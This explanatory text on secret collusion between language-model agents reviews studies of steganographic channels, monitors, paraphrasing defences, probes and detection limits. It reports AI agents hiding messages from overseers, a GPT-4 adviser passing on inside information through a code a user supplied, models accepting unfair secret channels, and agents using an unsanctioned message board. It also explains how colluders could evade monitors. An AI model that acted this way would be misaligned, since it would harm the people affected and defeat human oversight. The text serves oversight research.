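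Some of these messages look easy to read, but the same numbers did not always stand for the same plan. In Snowdrift, the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent was a row of 3s answered by a row of 5s. The payoff in this game is 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and the cooperative agent then cooperated while the selfish one defected. In the stag hunt, the most common exchange was a row of 4s from the cooperative agent answered by a row of 3s. It occurred in 18 of 50 games, and the cooperative agent then hunted the stag in nine of them and the hare in the other nine.

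Buscemi and colleagues also checked whether an agent's choice was related to the numbers it received. For each combination of model, game and personalities, they calculated the mutual information between the choice and the most frequent number in the message. In one-round games, the mutual information was statistically significant in 21 of 60 testable combinations when the numbers were a message, compared with about three expected by chance. It was significant in none of 53 when the numbers came from the generator.

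This does not show that the agents had invented a code, because agents that had written "random" numbers gave almost the same result, with 23 significant combinations out of 57. Some of the association may also arise because the second agent writes its numbers after reading the first agent's. Its reply could then be related to what the first agent was already planning to do, even if the first agent ignores it.

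The effects on cooperation followed no common pattern. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent cooperated 49 per cent of the time with no contact, but 34 per cent with decimal messages. Two selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 53 per cent of the time after exchanging decimal messages, but only 2 per cent after writing in English. Two cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59 per cent of the time when they saw only numbers from the random number generator, and 95 per cent in the other conditions. A change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that agents have communicated.

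The messages were easy to distinguish from random numbers, and Buscemi and colleagues recommend that overseers look for this difference. It is good evidence of structure but weaker evidence of communication, because all four models also fell short of true randomness when they were only trying to write random numbers. For Mistral Large and Claude Haiku, these attempts partly overlapped with the messages. An overseer who uses a perfect random number generator as the covertext distribution will therefore raise false alarms about agents that aren't sending messages. The right comparison is with what the same model writes when it has no message to send.

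The agents in this study were instructed to signal to a partner they already had. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that some language-model agents can also use a public channel to identify an unknown partner with the same hidden aim, often without alerting a monitor.

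## Secret collusion between language-model agents

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents also use steganography to hide the coordination from their overseers. Sellers who fix prices in messages that anybody can read are colluding, but not secretly. Southampton's tournament programs did not collude under the first definition, because the organisers had allowed teams. Murdoch and Zieliński's Connect-4 programs come closer to secret collusion, since they hid their handshake and the organisers did not expect them to collude.

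The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Agents may end up colluding secretly simply because a badly specified objective makes it pay.

### The agents and their monitor

In the formal model, several agents pursue their own tasks and write to each other in shared message logs. Every subgroup has its own log, so any two agents can exchange messages without including the rest. A monitor reads all the logs. The agents may encrypt messages only if the monitor can decrypt them, so to keep something from the monitor, they must hide it inside an innocent-looking message.

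Motwani and colleagues take the rest from Cachin, including the known covertext distribution and the condition that the receiver must learn something about the hidden message, but they describe detection more loosely. They write that an observer may find a text suspicious if it has little or no probability under the covertext distribution. But almost any long text has a tiny probability, even an innocent one. In the one-bit scheme on the A/B source, both letters are ordinary, and an observer can detect Alice only from their frequencies. Cachin's test avoids both problems by comparing the text's probabilities under the covertext and stegotext distributions.

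The weakest monitor in the threat model only reads messages, like Cachin's observer. A stronger one also reads each agent's internal state and can rerun the agent to see what it would do. Cachin's guarantee assumes that the observer lacks the key, so it does not cover this stronger monitor. If an agent keeps its key in its prompt, a monitor that reads the prompt can decode every hidden message. Active monitors can also insert messages into the logs or change the agents' internal states.

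### What secret collusion requires

The sender and receiver must agree on a set of possible hidden messages and on how to encode and decode them. For perfect security, they also need a secret key as long as the message. If their common knowledge points to a single scheme, they can use that scheme without discussing it. Common knowledge is something that both know, that both know the other knows, and so on without end. Otherwise, they have to look for a Schelling point, an option that stands out so much that each expects the other to choose it. For example, two people who lose each other in a strange town might both go to the main station.

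The messages must also leave the sender some choice of what to write. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts the spare entropy of typical messages between agents at several bits per token. Even at the 0.82 bits per token that Pang and Bai measured for Mistral, a 200-token message could hide up to 164 bits.

The agents also need a reason to collude. Motwani and colleagues write an agent's objective as

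J = g + h,

where g measures success at the main goal, such as the value of a portfolio, and h measures how well the agent respects other conditions, such as not committing fraud. Both kinds of collusion raise g, but only open collusion lowers h, so secret collusion gives the highest J. The paper also concludes that honest behaviour beats open collusion, but this follows only if the punishment is larger than the profit.

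This calculation assumes that secret collusion always escapes punishment. Suppose instead that the monitor accuses honest agents with probability α and colluding agents with probability 1 − β. If collusion earns a profit G and an accusation costs a fine F, then collusion pays whenever

G > F · ((1 − β) − α).

The factor after F is the monitor's advantage, which is at most √(ε ln 2 / 2) for an ε-secure system. If ε is 0.1 for everything the monitor reads before deciding, the advantage is at most 0.186, so the fine must be more than five times the profit to deter collusion. If ε is zero, no fine is large enough, because honest agents would pay it as often as colluding ones.

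### The 2024 evaluation

Finally, the agents need the ability to communicate in this way. Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all long since overtaken by newer models. In one set of tests, a model had to choose the same encoding scheme as a copy of itself, without any contact with the copy. The task was either to name a simple scheme or to settle on a series of steps.

In another test, a sender had to hide a secret word in a short text so that a receiver could recover it but an overseer could not. All three were copies of the same model. The sender and receiver shared a paragraph from a recent Wikipedia article that the overseer had never seen.

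| Model | Same simple scheme | Same series of steps | Word recovered by receiver only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 16% | 26% |

The paper reports that these abilities are highly correlated with general performance. This fits the results for simple schemes and secret words, but not for a series of steps, where the smallest Llama model did as well as GPT-4. When the models had to agree on a scheme written as computer code, Mixtral did slightly better than GPT-4 (26 per cent against 22 per cent).

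The secret-word test does not measure undetectability in Cachin's sense. The overseer knew from its instructions that the message hid a word, and it failed if it could not identify that word. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas had criticised early definitions of steganography for the same confusion between identifying a hidden message and detecting that there is one. In the paper's example, the secret word is "jellyfish", and the sender's text about a musician repeatedly mentions sea creatures and ocean currents. The overseer guessed the musician's name. An observer who had to decide only whether the text was ordinary writing about music might well have noticed something odd. The test also included no innocent texts, so the overseer's rate of false alarms is unknown.

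GPT-4 made more progress with the mathematics of perfect security. It could write valid couplings with up to ten rows and ten columns, while GPT-3.5 managed up to three of each. GPT-4 found the minimum-entropy coupling only for tables with two rows and two columns. With three rows and three columns, its coupling had 2 bits of entropy where 1.5 were possible. The extra half bit would reduce the channel's capacity but not its security. GPT-4 could encrypt a message with a key only when it could run code.

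In all these tests, the researchers had instructed the models to hide something, but in a separate case study, GPT-4 was told several times not to share information. It acted as an investment adviser with inside information and was warned that an overseer was reading its answers. It refused to give advice based on the information until the user supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked. GPT-4 then passed on the information. This was not spontaneous collusion, because the user had invited it, but it shows that a model's refusal can depend on whether it expects to be caught.

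Motwani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the models of the time could not use advanced steganography, and that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk of secret collusion. They also warned that the models' steganographic abilities were improving quickly.

### Signalling that training rewards

A model may also learn to hide messages because its training rewards the result. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025) produced steganography in language models by two methods. One was gradient-based reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The other was in-context reinforcement learning, in which the weights stay fixed and the model improves from feedback on its earlier attempts.

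"Hidden in Plain Text" (Mathew et al., 2024) reports the first demonstration that unintended steganographic collusion can arise from misspecified rewards. If the reward rises when agents share information and falls when an overseer notices, agents score best by sharing it covertly, even if nobody intended them to. The researchers designed their two methods to elicit steganography reliably, so the results show that such rewards can produce hidden signalling, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

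*Auditing a Hidden-Communication Failure Mode in Hybrid Attention* describes a model that learned to pass a single hidden bit to a receiver with the same weights. When the sender could see the bit, the receiver decoded it perfectly with all ten random seeds. In comparison runs where the sender could not see it, the receiver was right 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper explicitly does not claim to have found collusion in deployed systems or a channel that evades monitoring.

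Mathew and colleagues also tried to stop the hidden communication by having an overseer watch the models' outputs and by paraphrasing messages before they reached the receiver. Neither countermeasure fully prevented it.

A theorem by Motwani and colleagues helps explain the limits of paraphrasing. In their model, an agent first chooses a meaning and then chooses the words to express it. An ideal paraphraser replaces the words at random but preserves the meaning, so the hidden channel can carry no more than the entropy of the choice of meaning. Suppose an agent may report three findings in any order, and the paraphraser has to keep that order because it might matter. The choice among six orders then leaves a channel of up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

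Motwani and colleagues present this as a weakness of paraphrasing, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on how much hidden information gets through and does not prove that any does. If the task determines exactly what the agent must report, the limit is zero, and ideal paraphrasing closes the channel. A paraphraser that also changed the meaning could remove more hidden information, at the risk of spoiling the agents' work.

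Another possible countermeasure is to train the agents not to leak a particular secret, by penalising the mutual information between the secret and their messages. This fails against agents that share a key. In the Bible scheme, the verse that Alice sends is independent of her hidden message for anyone without the key, so the penalty would be zero even though Bob could read every bit. To detect the leak, the overseer would have to calculate the mutual information given the key, and the number of possible keys grows exponentially with their length.

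### Collusion that nobody requested

Agents with the means to collude may still decline to do so. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* by offering language models a private channel to one other player. The offer described the channel as secret and unfair to the other players, and a model could refuse without penalty. The channel worked only if the chosen partner also accepted. In separate trials, they offered secret strategic hints instead.

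Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the channel neutrally, as private but with no mention of unfairness, Claude always accepted it and Qwen did so 58 per cent of the time. Four newer frontier models also accepted under this wording. An offer that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to 16 per cent or less.

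Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether the models were willing because they had instructions to maximise their survival and points. When they removed these instructions, all eight open-weight models accepted as often as before. GPT-4.1 also accepted the channel as often as before, but its acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent.

One agent that reliably refuses can prevent many alliances. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude as their partner for the hints at least 95 per cent of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so at most 5 per cent of these offers led to an alliance.

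Four smaller models then played with the tools. In the card game Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim to have played a particular card, and may challenge the previous player's claim. Colluders with a private channel challenged 31 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before. Their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. About three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

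This is evidence of willingness to collude, not of skill at hiding it, because the researchers supplied the private channel. Agents have also coordinated without being offered one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The quoted messages are readable text, so the agents colluded without steganography.

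*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) concludes that the main barrier for frontier agents is now agreeing on a compatible hidden channel, rather than building a sophisticated one. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that such agents improvise covert channels despite their instructions.

### From leaked bits to harm

Overseers who cannot remove a covert channel can still limit its capacity, as Lampson proposed for the bill. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may do little to reduce harm when the sender and receiver are strategic, meaning that they can reason about what to send and how the other will interpret it.

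Removing every covert channel between agents is difficult. A learned agent has no complete specification, so nobody can certify that it leaks nothing. It often communicates through conventions that are arbitrary, like driving on the left or on the right, where others would have worked equally well. An outsider who cannot repeat the agent's training can neither predict nor reproduce these conventions. Objectives that reliably exclude harmful behaviour are also hard to specify. If two capable agents share suitable keys or other resources, they can construct channels that a passive observer with limited computing power cannot detect.

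The theorems on steganography support this claim for passive observers, but Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that no known scheme has a principled guarantee against active observers, who deliberately alter messages.

The customer is then left with a limit on the number of bits that can leak. According to Schroeder de Witt, this implies a limit on harm only if at least one of the following is true:

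- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

### One bit from a medical record

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to read patients' records and send bills to another company's agent. Each record has a million characters, or 8 million bits. The clinic cannot remove every covert channel from the bills, but it limits them to one hidden bit per patient. By the usual measure this is excellent protection, since at most one part in 8 million of a record can leak.

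Suppose the record shows whether the patient has an illness for which they would lose their job. A faulty program that leaked one random bit of the record would almost never reveal this. A strategic sender can work out that the other company most wants to know about the illness, and the receiver can work out that the hidden bit must refer to it, so the bit only has to mean yes or no. A patient who has the illness then loses their job even though nearly all of the record stays secret.

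The clinic would have to reduce the capacity much further to prevent this. If one patient in a hundred has the illness, the answer has an entropy of

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.081 bits.

With a suitable code over many patients, one hidden bit for every twelve patients would be enough to identify everyone who has the illness.

The signal may also be undetectable to someone who reads only the bills. Suppose the clinic's innocent agent rounds one bill in a hundred up to the next dollar, at random. A colluding agent instead rounds up the bills of exactly those patients who have the illness. If patients fall ill independently, the bills have the same distribution as before, so Cachin's relative entropy is zero. But an auditor who compared the bills with the records would soon notice the pattern.

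*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms, separating how a sender's messages depend on private information from the overall distribution of messages, which is all a passive monitor sees. It also points out that an honest sender may reveal private information. For example, a correct bill may list a drug that only patients with a particular illness take. In that case, preventing collusion would not protect the patient's privacy.

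### Testing the conditions

The first condition contrasts strategic agents with ordinary programs, which have no reason to prefer one part of the record to another, though a program's author may have one, as in Lampson's example of the bill. A spy who writes a billing program can decide beforehand which illness to look for, whereas an agent can choose the most harmful fact after reading the record, without anybody having planned the leak. A capacity limit was therefore never a safe limit on harm when the programmer was hostile, and with learned agents it may also fail when the programmer is honest.

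A strategic agent may also not want to harm the customer. Schroeder de Witt treats suitable goals as one way to achieve confinement elsewhere in the paper, but leaves this possibility out of the list of conditions. Zeng and Rudzicz's results suggest that relying on an agent's goals would be unwise, since the two models that refused an openly unfair advantage accepted it when the offer did not call it unfair.

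Whether agents can settle on the same fact is partly an empirical question. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models converged on conventions that stood out to them. The GPT-4 results showed good agreement on simple schemes but poor agreement on detailed ones. Choosing an obvious fact in a medical record may be more like choosing a simple scheme, but the agents must also agree on which feature of the bill carries the answer.

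Even if the fact does not stand out, the protection may not last. Specifying one of 1,000 facts that a sender might want to reveal takes about ten bits. At one bit per patient, the sender could use the first ten bills to name the fact and every later bill to give the answer. The receiver would need to have the same list in the same order and know when the naming ended. Unrelated agents would probably fail at this, but copies of the same model, or agents with access to the same documents, would have a better chance. Schroeder de Witt suggests that overseers may need to control what agents know in common, but concedes that it is unclear how.

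Reducing the capacity below the entropy of the harmful fact helps, but the threshold is less sharp than the condition implies. Suppose the clinic adds noise that flips the hidden bit 40 per cent of the time. The capacity falls to 0.029 bits per bill, well below the entropy of 0.081 bits. A "yes" then raises the probability that the patient has the illness only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. But if the clinic sends 100 bills for the same patient, the receiver can take the majority value of the hidden bits. This identifies about 98 per cent of the patients with the illness and wrongly flags about 2 per cent of the others. The clinic must therefore add up the capacity of every message that could concern the same fact.

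If the capacity were half the entropy, a sender with a suitable code could still reveal the answers for about half of the patients. A capacity below the entropy prevents complete disclosure, but the remaining harm depends on how far below it is.

Ordinary limits work much better when the harm is spread over the whole record. If the danger is that somebody will publish a patient's therapy notes, leaking one bit per bill is almost harmless, even with a strategic sender. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the classical reasoning holds in such cases. The argument therefore applies to short, damaging secrets, such as a diagnosis, a likely loan default or membership of a protected group.

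### Objections about compression and stronger observers

One objection is that this is ordinary compression. Shared knowledge serves as a codebook, and information theory has always allowed the sender and receiver to agree on one in advance. Schroeder de Witt accepts this description but replies that the danger comes from a strategic sender choosing what to preserve according to the harm it will do, not from compression itself.

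The objection is correct about the mathematics, since the limit on leaked bits holds for every possible code. The idea that a small leak can do great harm is also not new. Schroeder de Witt credits it to the field of quantitative information flow, which measures a leak by its value to an adversary instead of just counting bits. In that field, however, the analyst specifies in advance what the adversary values. Here the agents may choose which fact to leak, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks. The argument is best understood as a warning to designers who assume that a small capacity limits the possible harm.

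Another objection is that progress in AI helps overseers as well as colluders, since a more capable monitor can interpret messages better and find more channels. Schroeder de Witt answers that overseers improve mostly at tasks that do not limit harm. Agents can obscure their messages so that a monitor cannot interpret them, and authenticate them so that an overseer cannot pose as a fellow colluder to see who responds. Reducing a channel's capacity has little effect if the harmful fact needs only one bit.

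If a channel is perfectly secure, an overseer who sees only the messages gains nothing from being more capable. But colluders need to share a key and know the covertext distribution, and an overseer may be able to interfere with either. An overseer with access to records or internal states can also use greater capability to make comparisons that are impossible from the messages alone.

Experiments also give the objection some support. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among cooperating language-model agents, tested two countermeasures, and both significantly reduced collusion. The first was to audit the secret channel, which requires the overseer to know where the channel is and be able to read it. The second was to verify the claims that colluding agents made to the rest of the group, which an overseer can do without finding the channel.

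## What an observer can still do

An observer who only reads messages cannot tell a perfectly secure stegotext from an innocent message. An overseer of AI agents can often do more than read. She may be able to rewrite messages, restrict what the agents can send, test how they behave, or inspect the models that produce their text. Any of these can work against a hidden message that is statistically undetectable, but they also make honest agents less useful or lead the overseer to accuse some of them wrongly.

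### Rewriting messages

In the active-warden model, the observer receives each message S and passes on an altered version S′, chosen with probability P(S′|S). She must limit her changes so that honest correspondents can still use the messages they receive.

Rewriting a message reduces how much hidden information Bob can recover. It does not in itself help the observer detect a perfectly secure stegotext, since processing a message never makes detection easier. She learns something only if Bob's reaction gives him away, as it did with the telegram about the dead father.

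Suppose a long message contains 1,000 places where either of two synonyms would do. Innocent writers choose each synonym equally often, and Alice uses each choice to send one encrypted bit. If the observer makes every choice again by tossing a coin, Bob learns nothing. If she does this at a random half of the places, a quarter of Bob's bits are wrong. A choice with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 has an entropy of 0.811 bits, so the capacity of each place falls to

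1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

With an error-correcting code, Alice can still send up to about 189 bits. If the observer randomises 90 per cent of the places, the limit is about 7 bits.

Randomising synonyms does not change the meaning, so a message hidden in the choice of what to report can survive. In experiments by Mathew and colleagues, paraphrasing did not fully stop the hidden signals. Changing the content as well would distort honest reports, and even changing the wording can do harm in a contract or a computer program.

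Rewriting can also serve as a test for hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues describe how Anthropic applies it to the reasoning that a model writes for itself. Another model paraphrases the reasoning, and Anthropic trains one copy of an earlier model on the original text and another on the paraphrase. If the copy trained on the original performs better, the wording may have carried hidden information. Anwar and colleagues point out that the test can give a false alarm when the paraphrase drops a legitimate step, and can miss a code that survives paraphrasing.

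An active observer can also pose as a colluder, unless the agents authenticate their messages. Schroeder de Witt observes that authentication therefore involves a tradeoff, because it protects honest agents against impostors but also stops overseers from posing as colluders.

### Leaving less to choose

An overseer who sets the rules can reduce the entropy of the covertext. Suppose agents may communicate only through a form on which the sender ticks one of eight answers, and innocent agents tick each answer equally often. The form has an entropy of

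log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

so a perfectly secure message in it can contain at most three bits, whatever code the agents use. No code can exceed three bits even if Alice does not mind detection, because there are only eight answers.

The limit for perfect security is lower if some answers are more common than others. If innocent agents tick "no change" 93 per cent of the time and each of the other seven answers 1 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.56 bits. Alice could still send three bits by using all eight answers equally often, but she would report a change on seven forms out of eight, and an observer would soon notice.

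Alice cannot secretly pass information in an answer that is fully determined by a record the overseer can also read. Suppose the forms contain eight equally common answers. Alice could hide three bits in each form by answering falsely, and an overseer who read only the forms would not notice. Comparing the forms with the records would expose her first false answer. If a record leaves two answers equally acceptable, Alice can still hide one bit by choosing between them. Lampson's customer uses the same kind of check to close the channel, calculating the bill from published prices.

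The rules must also cover everything else about the submission, such as its timing and formatting. If innocent agents submit the form at a random minute of the hour, the submission time can carry log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits, nearly twice as many as the answer. A fixed timetable removes this channel. Formatting can carry information too. Ghanem (2026) notes in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* that software tools shrink the channel if they accept only structured input and strip extra spaces.

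A form with eight possible answers can carry three bits, so one form a day can carry 90 bits in a month. The strategic confinement argument shows that even one bit can do serious harm. Honest agents also can't use the form to report a problem that the eight answers don't cover. A comment box would let them report it, but would also reopen the covert channel.

### Games that expose alliances

Allies who communicate undetectably usually do so to act together, and an overseer can watch for the joint action instead. In *Deviate or Not*, Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) study coalition structure learning, in which a platform operator tries to find every coalition among n agents by choosing games for them to play.

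The basic game tests whether agent j is allied with agent i. Only j has a choice: if j cooperates, j loses 1 point and i gains 2, and if j defects, both get nothing. The operator proposes that j defect and observes whether j would rather cooperate. An agent with no ally in the game follows the proposal. But members of a coalition share their rewards, so if i is an ally, j prefers to cooperate because the pair gains a net 1 point.

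Testing every pair of 1,000 agents separately would take 499,500 games. The operator can instead combine many of these games into one round, which all agents play at the same time. Each agent makes a separate choice for each of several possible allies, and the operator sees only whether the agent chose to cooperate with at least one of them. If it did, the operator halves that agent's list of possible allies and repeats the test.

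Suppose agents 1 and 4 form one coalition and agents 2 and 3 form another. The operator doesn't know this and must consider 15 possible groupings of the four agents.

- In round one, each agent faces all those with lower numbers. Agent 2 faces agent 1 and defects. Agent 3 faces agents 1 and 2 and cooperates. Agent 4 faces agents 1, 2 and 3 and cooperates.
- In round two, agents 3 and 4 each face only agent 1. Agent 3 defects, so its ally must be agent 2. Agent 4 cooperates, so its ally is agent 1.

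The method needs at most about log₂ n + 2 rounds, or 12 for 1,000 agents. No method can do much better, because each round gives the operator at most n bits, one per agent, and identifying the coalition structure takes roughly n log₂ n bits. An earlier method, in which the operator learned only whether any agent would depart from the proposal, needed on the order of n log n rounds.

Real platforms usually cannot invent games at will, so Xu and colleagues also give a version for auctions in which the operator sets a separate minimum price for each bidder. It takes (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where n is the number of bidders and c is the size of the largest coalition. With 1,000 bidders and coalitions of up to five, that is about 67 auctions.

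Undetectable messages do not protect a coalition from this method, because the operator never reads them. A coalition can still protect itself by turning down the profit. The method assumes that coalitions always take the best available reward, but in the example a pair gives up only 1 point by pretending to be strangers, so it should pretend if its alliance is worth more than that. The operator can increase this loss by offering larger rewards, but has to supply them.

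The method can also lead the operator to suspect innocent agents. A generous agent may give up 1 point so that a stranger gains 2, which looks exactly like an alliance. In the experiments by Buscemi and colleagues, even language-model agents with selfish instructions often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. If agent 2 cooperates with agent 1 even once, in round one, out of generosity, the operator merges the two pairs and wrongly concludes that all four agents belong to a single coalition. Repeating the tests helps when the cooperation was accidental, but not when agents are consistently generous.

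### Watching a population of agents

Ghanem proposes a detector for markets and review systems in which the agents belong to different organisations. Nobody can inspect all the models, so the detector uses only messages, timing, calls to software tools and outcomes. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- mutual information between what agents write and what later happens, such as who wins a contract
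- whether outcomes depend on which agents are involved more than they would if the agents' identities were shuffled
- differences between the agents' wording and ordinary wording
- patterns in the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in the use of tools

The overseer sets the alarm threshold using episodes she knows are innocent, so that 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of them trigger false alarms. In the planned experiments, colluding agents will rig procurement auctions, inflate one another's reviews or influence decisions about code. They will revise their code up to eight times to evade the detector. Ghanem has not yet run these experiments, and the published result tables contain illustrative placeholders, so there is no evidence of how well the detector works.

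A shared key would defeat part of the design. Suppose one supplier ends its bids with "regards" or "best wishes", and another then bids high or low. If "regards" always comes before a high bid, the mutual information is up to one bit, and ten matches in a row would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. But using a fresh key bit for each signal, as in the Bible scheme, hides this link. The overseer then has to look for collusion in the bids themselves, such as suppliers taking turns to win. This evidence is ambiguous, because honest suppliers' bids also move together when they all respond to the same fuel price.

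Ghanem applies the limit that Cachin's definition places on an observer's advantage. If ε is 0.1 for everything the overseer observes, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect at most 19.6 per cent of colluding episodes. Cachin's own inequality, d(α,β) ≤ ε, gives a stricter limit of 9.8 per cent.

Ghanem also argues that detection is impossible below some rate of hidden communication and feasible above it. For agents that share a key and know the covertext distribution, the coupling results put this threshold at the full entropy of the covertext. An overseer who reads only messages should therefore not expect to catch capable colluders just because they communicate a lot. She has a better chance if their collusion also changes outcomes.

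### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues detect hidden messages by their effects, which removes the need for a covertext distribution. The overseer gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both answer a question that the overseer has chosen, once with the message and once without it. A reader's gain is the resulting improvement in its score, and the steganographic gap is

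gain of the receiver − gain of the sentinel.

The gap is zero if the message is equally useful to the receiver and the sentinel. A positive gap means the receiver can use something in the message that the sentinel cannot. Because only the receiver has the key, a positive gap can reveal even a perfectly secure stegotext.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues had a model keep track of a coin that was repeatedly turned over, and trained it to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The model's written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of a model that did not know the codewords by only about 4. A model that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 37 points. An ordinary model given more time to think often worked out a simple version of the code, and the gap shrank.

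The overseer can also use the gap to improve rewriting. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser by rewarding it for closing the gap and penalizing it for changing the original model's answers. Its paraphrases were almost as useful to a model without codewords as to the model that had written the reasoning. Unlike the coin-tossing observer, which destroys hidden content, this paraphraser makes it readable.

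The measured gap between the receiver and the sentinel depends on what the overseer asks them and how she scores their answers. Suppose the clinic's agent hides in each bill whether the patient has an illness that affects one person in a hundred. The sentinel is right 99 per cent of the time by always answering no, so the hidden bit improves the receiver's accuracy by only one percentage point. If the overseer instead scores the share of ill patients identified, the hidden bit raises the receiver's score from 0 to 100 per cent, while the sentinel's stays at 0. If she asks about something unrelated to the illness, she may find no gap.

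A code that anyone can read also produces no gap, even if its purpose is improper. In another experiment, a model learned from biased data to refuse loans to English applicants and grant them to Welsh ones, and it was penalised for mentioning nationality. It described the English applicants more negatively. An ordinary model could predict the decisions from these descriptions just as well, with 88 per cent accuracy, so the gap was not positive.

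False accusations arise when the sentinel is less capable than the receiver and gets less out of an innocent text. Comparing several sentinels reduces this risk. A receiver can also escape detection by deliberately answering badly. The overseer must also be able to replay the message, test the response safely and see the effect during the test. Schroeder de Witt questions whether the effects of a leak will always appear in time to prevent harm. The test would miss a receiver that stores the hidden message and acts on it a month later.

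### Reading the agents' internal states

An overseer who runs the models can look at their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise some property from these numbers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on committees of four agents, in which two agents had instructions to steer the vote secretly. The researchers combined the agents' scores in five ways, for example by taking the highest score or subtracting the average of the lower two from the average of the higher two.

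The performance measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range over the five methods for two of the four models.

| Kind of collusion | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes, as in training | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Six unfamiliar kinds, such as sabotage of code | 0.48–0.88 | 0.73–0.93 |
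| Hidden signals between blackjack players | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Collusion without instructions | 0.49–0.73 | – |

The blackjack result is encouraging because the players hid their signals in ordinary table talk. A Claude Sonnet model that read the conversations caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups, even after seeing examples of collusion. On the six unfamiliar kinds of collusion, however, the best method for Llama detected only 38 per cent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This figure is uncertain because the test had at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would raise the rate to nearly 3 per cent.

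In the test without instructions, two agents reviewing each other's work often approved it even though they could not exchange enough text to check it properly. Rose and colleagues leave open whether this was deliberate collusion or poor judgement, so the low scores may be partly due to doubtful labels.

The high scores also have a weakness, because every colluder in the training data had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. A probe trained by the original method could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another type of detector flagged 85 per cent of the refusers, almost as many as the colluders. An overseer who relied on these detectors would accuse agents for receiving an instruction to collude, even if they had refused it.

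Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its innocent examples. Before the committee voted, this probe detected 86 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But when they removed the instructions from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for distinguishing colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, because it had mostly learned to recognise the instructions. Recognising them can still be useful if an attacker has inserted them where the overseer cannot see them.

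The probe also responded to agents that had learned to collude through training, without such instructions. Its AUROC was 0.995, but at the usual threshold it also flagged 21 per cent of groups given honest training and 28 per cent of groups with unmodified agents, so the overseer would have to reset the threshold for each new setting. Colluders may also adapt. When Mohsin and Rahman told them about the monitor and asked them to evade it, detection fell from 87 to 55 per cent.

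To isolate the decision to collude, they gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to do so. The best probe trained on these choices detected 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 24 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Reading the discussion could not replace the probe, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the group's goal before the vote.

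Even these false-alarm rates are high if collusion is rare. Suppose one group in a thousand colludes and the overseer checks 100,000 groups. At the 1 per cent rate, the probe flags 45 colluding groups and 999 honest ones, so only about 4 per cent of the groups it flags are colluding. At the 0.1 per cent rate, it flags 24 colluding groups and about 100 honest ones, so 19 per cent are colluding. The overseer could use such a probe to choose which groups to investigate, but not to decide which to punish.
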